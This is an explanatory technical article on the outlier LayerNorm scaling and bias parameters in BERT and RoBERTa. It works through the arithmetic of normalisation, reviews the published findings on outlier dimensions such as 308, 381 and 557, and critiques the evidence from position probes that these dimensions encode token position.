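# Outlier LayerNorm parameters in BERT and the evidence that they encode position

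## How BERT receives position and what LayerNorm does to it

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, which other programs can use to classify a sentence, find the names in it or answer a question about it. Researchers at Google published it in 2018. An operation called LayerNorm rescales the numbers at regular points in the network, and after training, a few of LayerNorm's parameters have values far from all the others. Several groups have connected these outliers with how BERT represents the positions of words. How strong that connection can be depends on how BERT receives position information and what LayerNorm can do with it.

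### From text to hidden states

Most of the outlier work examines BERT-base, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the model's input. BERT takes one or two stretches of text at a time, called segments, and splits them into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, so *flightless* becomes *flight* and *##less*. It also inserts special tokens that don't stand for any word. [CLS] always comes first, and [SEP] ends each segment.

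Every token gets a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned embeddings. The token embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. The segment embedding marks the token as part of the first or the second segment. The position embedding depends only on the token's slot, and each of the 512 slots has its own. [CLS] always fills slot 0, so its token embedding always occurs with the first position embedding, as Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) point out in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. On ordinary inputs, researchers therefore can't distinguish an effect of being first from an effect of being [CLS].

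In the main training task, masked language modelling, BERT predicts 15% of the tokens, picked at random. Of the picked tokens, 80% become a [MASK] marker, 10% become a random token and 10% stay as they are. In a second task, BERT predicts whether the second segment followed the first in the source text. To save computing time, Devlin and colleagues used inputs of 128 tokens for the first 90% of their million training steps and 512 tokens for the rest, "to learn the positional embeddings". So the embeddings for slots 128 and up were not trained until the last 100,000 steps.

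Google's code, in the copy on GitVerse, applies LayerNorm to the summed vectors once before the first layer. Twelve layers follow, each with the two parts that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced with the Transformer, the family of networks to which BERT belongs:

- Attention mixes information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by a constant, gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns one token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted average of all the values. BERT-base runs twelve such computations, called heads, side by side in every layer.
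- The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights for every token.

A residual connection around each part adds the part's input to its output. A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it after a given layer. Each of the vector's 768 coordinates is called a dimension, and the dimensions are numbered from 0.

### Why the encoder needs position embeddings

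Nothing in these layers refers to a token's place in the text, as *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) shows algebraically. If the rows of a matrix X are the tokens' vectors, S is the matrix of attention weights and W is the matrix that produces the values, then attention outputs SXW. Shuffling the tokens with a permutation matrix P changes the input to PX and the weights to PSPᵀ, because each score depends only on the two tokens involved. The output becomes PSPᵀPXW, and since PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PSXW, the old output with its rows shuffled. The feed-forward network, the residual connections and LayerNorm all work on one row at a time, so they preserve the shuffle, and so does the whole stack of layers.

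Without position embeddings, then, "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" would give *cat* the same hidden state in every layer, and the two occurrences of *the* would be indistinguishable. People call this a bag-of-words model. (Strictly, BERT would have two bags when its input has two segments, since the segment embeddings would still mark which token belongs to which.)

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained masked language models with and without position information, using the architecture of RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the masked word, was 4.06 with learned position embeddings and 147.18 with none.

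Losing position information should also hurt the model more as more tokens are masked, because an order-blind model gives every [MASK] in a segment the same hidden state and therefore the same prediction. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, varied the share of masked tokens and found that position information matters more as that share rises. They also found that masked models without position encodings could not reconstruct position from word co-occurrence.

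The argument requires bidirectional attention. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, states the result as a theorem about any Transformer without a positional signal, which is too broad. In left-to-right models such as the GPT series, a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. This breaks the symmetry, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) also notes. Haviv and colleagues trained left-to-right models with 1.3 billion parameters and got a perplexity of 13.10 without position encodings and 13.05 with learned ones. They conjecture that a model without the encodings can in effect count the tokens before each one. BERT has no causal mask, so almost all the position information in its hidden states must come from the position embeddings, with a little from the segment embeddings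 and special tokens.

### Slot, distance and word order

A position embedding identifies a slot in the input sequence. "Position" can also mean the distance between two tokens, or the word order that tells a reader who did what to whom. Some of these can easily change while others stay the same.

In an example from Dufter and colleagues, "The cat chased the dog." has *cat* in slot 2 and *dog* in slot 5, counting [CLS] as slot 0. Adding "Suddenly," at the front moves the two nouns to slots 4 and 7, because the word and the comma take a slot each. The nouns are still three slots apart, and the meaning hardly changes. *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer* (2022) adopts the design principle that a representation should be robust to a shift of the whole text, a property that relative positions have and absolute positions lack.

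The distance and direction between two words do not determine a sentence's meaning either. In both "The dog chased the cat" and "It was the dog that the cat chased", *dog* comes three positions before *cat*, but the animals have swapped roles. Working out who chased whom takes grammar as well as relative position.

BERT can in principle compute distances from slot numbers, and attention is the place to do it. If each vector is a token embedding u plus a position embedding p, the score for a pair of tokens splits into four terms: one from the two token embeddings, two that mix a token embedding with a position embedding, and one that depends on the two position embeddings alone. A head can learn weights that make this last term large whenever the second slot comes just before the first, and it then attends to the previous token whatever the words are. (In BERT the first LayerNorm comes between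 the sum and the first attention computation, so the terms also pick up its rescaling.)

Whether BERT learns how positions relate has to be tested, because its position embeddings don't start with that information. The fixed sine and cosine vectors of Vaswani and colleagues encode distance by design, because for any offset k, one linear function maps the vector for every slot to the vector k slots later. BERT's learned position embeddings start as unrelated random vectors. *Encoding word order in complex embeddings* (2019) argues that when position vectors are trained independently in this way, a network can infer that two words are in different slots, but almost nothing about how far apart they are or which comes first.

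That seems too pessimistic about what training can achieve, though it is fair about what is there without training. Theory doesn't add much here. Cirrincione proves that, under three conditions, the best possible set of learned position embeddings gives every slot its own vector. One of the conditions is that swapping any two slots increases the loss, which is already close to the conclusion. Cirrincione also makes the more interesting conjecture that nearby slots should get nearby vectors, but proves it only for an idealised training regime where the loss is almost linear in the position embeddings. So a classifier that recovers slot numbers from BERT's hidden states is evidence about slots, but distance and word order each need separate evidence.

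### LayerNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation to make training faster and more stable. It takes one token's vector at a time. Write h(p,i) for the value at position p (meaning the slot, here and below) and dimension i. LayerNorm computes the mean μ(p) and the standard deviation σ(p) of the 768 values at that position, and then

x(p,i) = (h(p,i) − μ(p)) / σ(p)

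y(p,i) = γ(i)·x(p,i) + β(i)

The first line gives every vector mean 0 and variance 1, though implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. In the second line, the scaling factor γ(i) is a learned multiplier for dimension i, and the bias β(i) is a learned constant added to the same dimension. Ba and colleagues specify the same γ and β for every position in a sequence, so neither has an index p.

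Normalisation also makes the dimensions depend on each other. The squares of a token's 768 normalised values always add up to 768, so a token with a very large value in one dimension must have smaller values elsewhere. No single x(p,i) can exceed about 27.7 in size, so y can exceed that only because of γ or β.

By default, γ starts at 1 and β at 0 in every dimension, so LayerNorm begins as plain normalisation and anything unusual in its parameters comes from training. Each BERT layer has two LayerNorms, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network, at the layer's output. Including the one after the embeddings, BERT-base has 25 LayerNorms in its encoder. Together they have 38,400 parameters, about 0.035% of the model's total.

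BERT adds the residual first and then normalises the sum, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) call Post-LN in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. For a part F of the layer with input h, the result is LayerNorm(h + F(h)). GPT-2, OpenAI's left-to-right model from 2019, uses Pre-LN, as *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) notes. It normalises before each part and computes h + F(LayerNorm(h)), so no γ or β acts directly on the running sum h as it passes up the network. In BERT, every hidden state that leaves a layer has just been scaled by γ and shifted by β, so an extreme value in either can show up immediately in the hidden states of every token.

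### Why the bias cancels between positions

Take two positions, p and q, and subtract their outputs in the same dimension:

y(p,i) − y(q,i) = γ(i)·(x(p,i) − x(q,i))

The bias shifts the values at all positions by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference between two positions and cannot by itself distinguish them, however large it is. The scaling factor stretches or shrinks a difference already present in the normalised input.

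Suppose that one dimension has normalised values of −1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 at slots 1, 2 and 3. Four settings of the parameters give these outputs:

| γ | β | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 2 − slot 1 | Slot 3 − slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.90 | 5.02 | 5.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

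Raising β from 0 to 5 makes every value large but doesn't change the differences between values. Raising γ to 3 triples those differences. In the last row, where γ is small and β is large, the dimension would stand out at every token in a plot of hidden states, even though it is nearly constant. Almost all of its size comes from β, and any information it carries about position appears in the second decimal place.

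A small γ preserves the positional information, and a linear classifier can recover the original spacing by scaling the dimension back up. Only γ = 0 erases the information, by reducing the dimension to the constant β. But BERT's later layers have fixed weights after training, so a difference of 0.12 gives them a much weaker signal than one of 3.6.

A bias β that adds a large constant to one dimension at every token can magnify a difference between positions at the next LayerNorm. The constant enters the next residual sum, which that LayerNorm divides by a σ(p) that varies from token to token. If the constant is 20, and σ is 1.2 at one token and 1.6 at another, the constant becomes about 16.7 and 12.5 (ignoring the subtraction of the mean). The two tokens now differ by more than 4 in that dimension, and the gap is proportional to β. The bias still can't create a difference between positions,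 because σ differs only if the two tokens' vectors already differed in some other way.

The shuffling argument also applies to the network as a whole. LayerNorm processes each row separately with the same parameters, so no choice of γ and β, however extreme, could make an encoder without position embeddings sensitive to order. When position embeddings are present, a large γ can amplify their effect on a dimension, but it amplifies all other variation in that dimension by the same factor, including differences between rare and common words or between [CLS] and a comma. The value of γ alone is not enough to distinguish these sources of variation.

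## Extreme values found by inspecting trained models

Two groups found the outliers independently, one by examining LayerNorm's parameters and the other by examining hidden states. For this kind of inspection, researchers look for unusual values in a published model without training or changing it. Examining hidden states also requires running text through the model.

### Starting from the parameters

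Kovaleva and colleagues examined 12 of BERT-base's 25 LayerNorms, the one at the output of each layer. For each, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 768 scaling factors (γ) and, separately, of the 768 biases (β). A dimension counts as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its γ and β are both at least three standard deviations from their respective means. The only outliers in the uncased BERT-base, which converts all text to lower case first, are dimensions 308 and 381.

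The criterion is strict mainly because the same dimension must meet it in several layers. If the parameters followed a bell curve, about 2 of the 768 in each set would lie beyond 3σ. The real distributions have heavier tails, with 4 to 24 such scaling factors and 2 to 9 such biases per layer. A coincidence is most likely in layer 2, which has 24 scaling factors and 8 biases beyond 3σ. Even there, if the two sets were independent, an outlying scaling factor and an outlying bias would share a dimension only about a quarter of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain such an overlap at the same dimension in six layers.

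Kovaleva and colleagues reported outliers in all six models they studied, but this rule worked for only four: BERT-base, BERT-medium, BERT-small and multilingual BERT. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, they required a dimension to pass in only a third of the layers. For RoBERTa-base, whose scaling factors had a somewhat different distribution, they lowered the threshold to 2σ.

Lowering the threshold from 3σ to 2σ for RoBERTa is a large change. In a normal distribution, about 35 of 768 values lie beyond 2σ, and a dimension is about 280 times as likely to have both its γ and its β beyond 2σ as beyond 3σ. The repetition of outliers across layers still rules out chance. But the threshold was chosen after inspecting the model, so the number of outliers in RoBERTa depends partly on that choice.

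Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, call the original definition "not entirely formal" and add a condition about behaviour. Not every dimension with extreme parameters matters much to the model, so they keep only those whose removal is at least five times as damaging on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. This is a sensible way to pick dimensions to study, but it makes outliers important by definition, so testing whether extreme parameters matter requires going back to the purely numerical rule.

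### The rule applied to dimensions 308 and 381

Kovaleva and colleagues list the mean, the standard deviation and the two outliers' values for every output LayerNorm in BERT-base. In layer 1, the scaling factors have mean 0.756 and standard deviation 0.056. Dimension 308 has γ = 0.343, about 7.4 standard deviations below the mean. The biases have mean −0.037 and standard deviation 0.099, and its β = −1.325 is about 13.0 standard deviations below the mean. Both distances are well over the threshold of 3 standard deviations, so dimension 308 meets the outlier criterion in layer 1.

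The same calculation for all 12 layers gives these distances from the mean, in standard deviations:

| Layer | 308: γ | 308: β | 308 passes | 381: γ | 381: β | 381 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.4 | −13.0 | yes | −6.3 | 1.8 | no |
| 2 | −6.8 | −7.5 | yes | −7.2 | 3.6 | yes |
| 3 | −8.5 | −0.5 | no | −5.8 | 2.0 | no |
| 4 | −5.7 | 2.1 | no | −9.6 | 2.8 | no |
| 5 | −5.0 | 4.5 | yes | −10.7 | −1.0 | no |
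| 6 | −3.8 | 7.3 | yes | −11.4 | −6.0 | yes |
| 7 | −2.2 | 13.0 | no | −12.4 | −4.8 | yes |
| 8 | 11.8 | 15.3 | yes | −15.8 | 5.2 | yes |
| 9 | 18.7 | 2.6 | no | −13.5 | 11.8 | yes |
| 10 | 10.6 | −6.7 | yes | −9.1 | 5.1 | yes |
| 11 | 13.8 | −9.2 | yes | −10.2 | 18.7 | yes |
| 12 | −13.3 | 4.9 | yes | −3.6 | 0.0 | no |

Dimension 308 passes in 8 of the 12 layers and dimension 381 in 7, one more than the minimum. With the 2σ threshold used for RoBERTa, 308 would pass in 11 layers and 381 in 8 or 9, depending on how one rounds its bias in layer 3.

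Most of the failures to exceed 3σ come from the bias, β, which is within 3σ at dimension 308 in layers 3, 4 and 9, and at dimension 381 in layers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 12. Only one is due to γ, at dimension 308 in layer 7, where β is 13σ from the mean. At dimension 308, β is negative in layers 1 to 3, positive in layers 4 to 9, negative in layers 10 and 11, and positive in layer 12. The parameter values therefore vary across layers, while the indices of the outlier dimensions stay the same.

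The scaling factors have a less obvious feature. Kovaleva and colleagues describe the outliers as "high-magnitude normalization parameters", but most of these γ values are unusually *small*. Dimension 381 has a below-average scaling factor in every layer, and in layers 4 to 9 it has the smallest of all 768. Dimension 308 has a small γ in layers 1 to 7 and 12, and a large one only in layers 8 to 11. (Their appendix does note that the outliers rank among the largest or the smallest parameters.)

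In layer 11, dimension 381 stands out because of its large bias (β = 1.234). With this bias and a small γ (0.185), normalised inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between 1.05 and 1.42. With the layer's average parameters, the same inputs would produce outputs between −0.86 and 0.78.

In other layers, the parameters of the output LayerNorm can't produce the extreme values. Kovaleva and colleagues found high values at dimension 308 in the hidden states of most layers. In layer 3, that dimension has γ = 0.408 and β = −0.070, so an output of −5 would require a normalised input of about −12. An extreme value in that layer must therefore have been extreme before the scaling, and the small γ reduces it.

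### Starting from the hidden states

Luo (2020), in *Catch the "Tails" of BERT*, took 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review snippets, and picked one token from each. Recording that token's hidden state after each of the 12 layers gave 12,000 vectors each for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. In BERT, dimension 557 had the smallest of the 768 values in 96.3% of the vectors, compared with the 0.13% expected if every dimension were equally likely to have it. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 had the largest value in every vector, and dimension 77 had the smallest in 87.7%.

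That paper did not explain where the values came from. The later version, *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, added Kulmizev and Mao as authors and linked the values to position embeddings. It reports nearly the same figures: 96.60% of vectors for dimension 557, all vectors for 588, and 88.19% for 77.

These percentages measure how consistent the index is, not how extreme the value is, since every vector has a minimum. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's share. For random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, one dimension of BERT contributed 54% of the average similarity in layer 1 and 88% in layer 11, where the next largest contributed 0.3%. RoBERTa had two such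 dimensions, with shares of 73% and 19% in layer 7. This matches Luo's count of one in BERT and two in RoBERTa.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, encountered the same values as an obstacle to quantization. Quantization saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, usually on one evenly spaced scale for a whole set of hidden states. A few extreme numbers stretch that scale, leaving too little precision for the others. Bondarenko and colleagues marked values more than six standard deviations from the mean and found that a few fixed dimensions were responsible for them across many inputs, in all layers of BERT-base. BERT-large, RoBERTa and a distilled RoBERTa had a similar problem.

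In layer 11, Bondarenko and colleagues found the extreme values in the output of the feed-forward network, before the output LayerNorm. In the arithmetic for layer 3 above, at least part of the extreme value was also present before LayerNorm applied the γ and β that Kovaleva and colleagues examined.

Studies differ on whether the outlier dimensions are roughly constant, which matters because a constant dimension would carry no information about position. Luo and colleagues write that the values "show little variance across vectors", while Timkey and van Schijndel find disproportionately high variance in them. Both descriptions can be true of the same dimension if its values are all far from zero and vary little compared with that distance but a lot compared with the values in other dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from BERT's layer 11, the similarities computed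 from the remaining 767 dimensions explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original similarities. Removing a constant dimension would have changed the average similarity but left the differences between pairs mostly intact, so the dimension clearly varies from token to token, at least in the later layers.

### Which dimensions, in which models

The two groups name different dimensions for BERT-base because Luo and colleagues studied the cased model, which keeps capital letters, and Kovaleva and colleagues studied the uncased one. The two models have separate vocabularies and were trained separately. Puccetti and colleagues confirmed dimensions 308 and 381 in the uncased model.

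The numbering of the dimensions is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect outliers at the same index in two training runs. Swapping coordinates 308 and 557 in the embeddings, the LayerNorm parameters and every weight matrix that reads or writes hidden states would not change the network's predictions. Which coordinate becomes extreme presumably depends on the random starting values and the order of the training data. When Luo and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa-base, its outliers appeared in different dimensions from those of the published model.

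Both groups used RoBERTa-base from Hugging Face, a public model repository, so they examined the same parameters. Their agreement on dimensions 77 and 588 is good evidence that the two methods detect the same thing, but not that training a RoBERTa tends to produce outliers at those dimensions.

| Model | Dimensions | Where the extreme values are | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 308, 381 | LayerNorm parameters | Kovaleva and colleagues |
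| BERT-base, cased | 557 | Hidden states | Luo and colleagues |
| BERT-base, retrained with another random seed | 218, 674 | LayerNorm parameters | Puccetti and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | 77, 588 | Both | Kovaleva and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
| Multilingual BERT | 159, 327, 757 | LayerNorm parameters | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-small | 276, 444 | LayerNorm parameters | Kovaleva and colleagues |
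| BERT-medium, as published | 400, 427 | LayerNorm parameters | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-large | 18, 136, 466, 933 (candidates) | LayerNorm parameters | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-large | 896, then 678, 122 and 928 | Hidden states | Luo and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | 631, 673, 981 | Hidden states | Luo and colleagues |
| Distilled BERT | 557 | Hidden states | Luo and colleagues |
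| Distilled RoBERTa | 77, 588 | Hidden states | Luo and colleagues |

The distilled models, which are smaller copies of the base models, have their outliers at the same dimensions. This is expected because their makers initialised them with layers from the larger models.

Kovaleva and colleagues report in a footnote that Google's and Hugging Face's versions of BERT-base have the same configuration, but their outliers are in different places and have opposite signs. Converting a model from one file format to another can't move a parameter or flip its sign, so the two versions probably come from different training runs. The name "BERT-base" is therefore not precise enough for anyone repeating this work.

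BERT-large doesn't fit the picture of one coordinate that is extreme from bottom to top. In its hidden states, Luo and colleagues found an outlier at dimension 896 in layers 1 to 10, at 678 in layers 10 to 17, at 122 in layers 16 to 19 and at 928 in layers 19 to 23, with none in the last layer. No dimension covers half of the 24 layers. This may be related to why Kovaleva and colleagues had to relax their rule for BERT-large, although their four candidates are all different from Luo's. (They ended up with three outliers, presumably because one candidate didn't have its extreme γ and extreme β in enough of the same layers.)

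### From position embeddings to LayerNorm

Luo and colleagues looked for the source of the extreme values in the input embeddings. Of BERT's 512 position embeddings, only the one for slot 0 has a large negative value at dimension 557. In RoBERTa, the position embeddings from the fourth on have extreme values at dimensions 77 and 588.

RoBERTa's extreme values probably begin at the fourth position embedding because its code starts counting positions at 2. The first two embeddings therefore never apply to a real token. The third belongs to the start marker, RoBERTa's counterpart to [CLS], and the fourth to the first ordinary token. BERT has an extreme value only in the first slot, while RoBERTa, if this explanation is right, has them in every slot except the first. Either pattern alone distinguishes the start of the input from everything after it, but not slot 5 from slot 50.

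Hidden states in RoBERTa partly fit this reading. Luo found that the vectors whose minimum was not in dimension 77 belonged to the start marker. Their minimum was in dimension 453 (95.1% of the time) or 551 (4.9%). But the maximum was in dimension 588 for the start marker as well as for other tokens, so that value must come from something other than the start marker's own position embedding.

LayerNorm's parameters contain matching values. In BERT, γ is unusually large at dimension 557, and in RoBERTa, β is unusually large at 77 and 588. Luo and colleagues propose the following account of how an extreme value in a position embedding reaches every hidden state:

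1. During training, one dimension of the position embeddings becomes extreme because this helps with the task. In BERT, it may help to tell the first position apart from the others.
2. Normalisation shrinks the extreme value, and LayerNorm's learned parameters reconstruct it. But γ and β apply to every token, so the change isn't confined to the first.
3. The residual connections add the result to the output of each later part, which carries it up through the network.

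For RoBERTa, the second step works as described, because a large β also shifts tokens whose values in that dimension were ordinary. Kovaleva and colleagues' list of candidate dimensions for RoBERTa supports this. It includes nine dimensions with outlier biases in the output LayerNorms and has no entry for scaling factors. Among the nine are 77 and 588, as well as 453 and 551, the two dimensions where Luo found the minimum for the start marker.

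This account does not fully explain BERT's extreme values. A large γ leaves normalised values near zero close to zero, yet dimension 557 holds the minimum in nearly all vectors, whatever the token. Something must push the value down for every token before γ enlarges it. The term "bias neuron" describes a dimension whose size comes from β, so it suits RoBERTa better than BERT.

The push could come from at least two sources. Attention could spread it, since any token that attends to [CLS] receives a share of what slot 0 contains. It could also come from the linear maps at the end of the attention part and the feed-forward network. Each adds a constant, called a bias, to its output just before the residual sum and LayerNorm. (LayerNorm's β is also called a bias, but it is a separate parameter.) In the uncased BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers at dimension 308 in both linear maps'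 biases. If the cased model has the same at 557, a linear map's bias and a large γ could together produce an extreme value at every token.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, describe a case where γ accounts for much of the extreme output. They examined a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2. In a LayerNorm after attention, both γ and the output have a sharp peak at dimension 308. The outputs go down to about −60, while the biases range from about 0 to 3. Given the limit of 27.7 on normalised values, γ at that dimension must be at least 2.

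Wei and colleagues then moved γ out of the LayerNorm and into the next computations, without changing the network's results. The outliers in the LayerNorm's output became weaker but did not disappear, so γ amplifies values that are already somewhat extreme. The cosine similarity between the output rounded to 6 bits and the exact values rose from 93.3–98.6%, depending on the layer, to 98.7–99.4%.

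This large γ after attention contrasts with the small γ at dimension 308 in most output LayerNorms. If the peak also appears in the early layers, the two LayerNorms in a layer have opposite effects on this dimension: the one after attention enlarges it, and the output LayerNorm shrinks it. Neither set of parameters alone would then be enough to determine or explain the dimension's size in the hidden states.

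### Why a matching index is not a cause

Some match between the outlier dimensions of the position embeddings and those of the LayerNorm parameters is likely whatever the origin of the outliers. The residual connections add vectors coordinate by coordinate, so dimension 557 of the position embeddings feeds directly into dimension 557 of every later sum. Once any part of the network makes a coordinate extreme, gradient descent adjusts all the other parameters at that coordinate to suit. In the uncased BERT-base, dimension 308 is an outlier in both kinds of LayerNorm, the feed-forward network's output weights and the two linear-map constants. The shared index alone is no reason to think the outliers started in the position embeddings.

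At least three training histories would produce the same match in the finished model. The position embedding could have become extreme first, as Luo and colleagues suggest. LayerNorm or the feed-forward network could have made the coordinate large for some other reason, and the position embedding could have adapted to that. Or the source could be something that accompanies position 0, such as the [CLS] token. A few months later, Timkey and van Schijndel left unifying the LayerNorm, position and token frequency accounts to future work. Puccetti and colleagues treat the LayerNorm and position accounts as rivals but suggest that both mechanisms may play a role, since removing one of BERT's two outlier dimensions does the most harm in the middle layers and removing the other does the most harm near the top. This suggests that the two dimensions have different functions, but it doesn't show how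 either arose.

In a brief experiment, Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at the outlier dimensions in up to 95% of tokens. To check whether the input was responsible, they set selected entries to zero in each of the three embedding tables and in the LayerNorm that follows them, and concluded that the distortion doesn't come from the input embeddings. This counts against the simplest explanation, in which the residual connections merely pass on a value from the bottom of the network. In the uncased model, later layers can evidently produce the extreme values by themselves. The position embeddings could still have started the process early in training, before the later layers' weights took over, and a test on the finished model can't rule that out.

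## What probes and correlations say the outlier dimensions carry

A value can be extreme without encoding anything about its token. To find out what the outlier dimensions encode, researchers have trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a token's position in the input, from hidden states. They have also compared the values at those dimensions with properties of the tokens. The probe results link the outliers to position most directly, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear.

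### The position probe

Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a token's slot from its hidden state. It has 768 inputs, one per dimension, and 300 classes, one per slot, because every sentence in SST-2 is shorter than 300 tokens. If v(i) is the hidden state's value at dimension i, and w(k,i) is the probe's weight for slot k at that dimension, the score for slot k is

s(k) = w(k,0)·v(0) + w(k,1)·v(1) + … + w(k,767)·v(767)

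and the probe predicts the slot with the highest score. Most linear classifiers also add an intercept to each score, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. This one has no intercept. Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, for 10 epochs.

The probes were almost perfect in the lowest three layers of both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. Accuracy then fell gradually towards the top, and RoBERTa's higher layers kept more position information than BERT's. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) found a similar loss in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, where they trained a six-layer BERT-like model with learned position embeddings. Its final layer lost most of the information about tokens' positions in the document's structure. They attribute this to masked language modelling, which uses the last hidden state to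 predict a word.

High accuracy shows that the slot number is somewhere in the 768 dimensions. To locate it, Luo and colleagues adapted a method from Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, who ranked dimensions by the size of their probe weights. Luo and colleagues objected that a large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is close to zero. They therefore defined a dimension's contribution as

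c(i) = |w(i)·v(i)|

(The probe has 300 weights per dimension and the formula has one, so w(i) is presumably the weight for the predicted slot.)

By this measure, dimension 557 contributes the most in every layer of BERT. In RoBERTa, the top two dimensions are 588 and 77, with 588 first in every layer. Luo and colleagues concluded that all three dimensions are related to positional information.

### How a constant can get a high contribution

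The measure has a more basic problem: a dimension can score highly on it without varying at all.

 

A dimension with the same large value for every token can't help distinguish positions. But multiplying that value by a weight gives a constant that can serve as the missing intercept, and the dimension then gets a high contribution. A large LayerNorm bias β, which cancels between positions, can produce such a dimension. This is an argument from the formula, not a published finding.

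A small example has two slots and three dimensions. Dimensions a and b carry the position signal, with a value of 1 in slot 1 and 2 in slot 2. Dimension c is always 10. An intercept-free probe can separate the slots with weights of −1, −1 and 0.3 for slot 1, and 1, 1 and −0.3 for slot 2:

| Token | a | b | c | Score for slot 1 | Score for slot 2 | Contributions of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
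| In slot 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| In slot 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | −2 − 2 + 3 = −1 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2, 2, 3 |

The probe gets both tokens right, and c contributes the most to each prediction even though it carries no information about position. The gap would grow if more dimensions shared the signal. With 20 dimensions like a, the constant c would have to supply an offset of 30, while each informative dimension would still contribute 1 or 2.

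A second problem is that contribution depends partly on a property of the weights that doesn't affect the probe's output. In the same example, adding 1 to both of c's weights raises both scores by 10, so the predictions stay the same, but c's contribution jumps from 3 to 13 or 7. A dimension with very large values can therefore have a high contribution even if its weights are close to their random initialization.

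An offset would be useful on SST-2, because every sentence has a slot 1, few have a slot 60, and none has a slot 299. A good probe therefore needs higher baseline scores for the early slots. Training would also tend to put this offset on the outlier dimension. Luo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that gives different weights steps of roughly similar size. A step in a weight changes the score in proportion to the value it multiplies, so steps in the outlier dimension's weights, which multiply the largest values, change the score most.

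### Whether the outlier dimension is nearly constant

The argument applies most directly if dimension 557 varies little, which Luo and colleagues suggest, though they don't report its variance. An appendix by Timkey and van Schijndel provides a better test. They measured Euclidean distances between tokens in BERT, removed the dimension with the highest variance, and calculated how much of the variation in the original distances the remaining dimensions explained. A constant dimension adds nothing to a Euclidean distance because the difference between any two tokens on that dimension is zero.

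In layers 1 to 3, the remaining dimensions explained at least 99.3% of the variation. The figure was 96.9% in layer 8, fell to 76.2% in layer 10 and 43.4% in layer 11, and returned to 99.0% in layer 12. So in the layers where the position probe is almost perfect, no single dimension has much effect on the distances between tokens. This fits the missing-intercept account, though it doesn't rule out a small position signal in dimension 557. In layers 10 and 11, one dimension varies widely and could carry a lot of information, but the probe recovers less about position there.

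(The same appendix can't settle the matter for RoBERTa. Its Euclidean figures for that model are identical to the cosine figures in every layer, which is probably a copying mistake.)

Dimension 557 could also get only limited information from the position embeddings, since only the embedding for slot 0 is extreme there. A probe that could detect only whether a token was first would reach at most 8% accuracy on a 25-token sentence, by labeling slot 0 correctly and assigning all the other tokens to a single slot, which would be right for one of them. Near-perfect accuracy needs much finer information, most of which must come from other dimensions or from smaller differences in this one.

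### Controls that would decide it

Four changes to the experiment would help to distinguish a dimension that carries position from one that supplies an offset:

| Control | If the dimension only supplies an offset | If it carries position |
|---|---|---|
| Add an intercept to the probe | Its contribution may fall | Its contribution stays high |
| Centre the inputs by subtracting each dimension's mean | Its contribution falls to almost zero | Its contribution stays high |
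| Train a probe with an intercept on this dimension alone | Accuracy is no better than always guessing the commonest slot | Accuracy is better than that |
| Train a probe with an intercept on the other 767 dimensions | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls, unless other dimensions carry the same information |

Adding an intercept is the weakest of these repairs. In the example, plain gradient descent starting from zero would change c's weight ten times as fast as the intercept, and each unit of change in that weight would affect the score ten times as much, so about 99% of the offset would still come from c. Centring removes the problem because it makes c 0 for every token.

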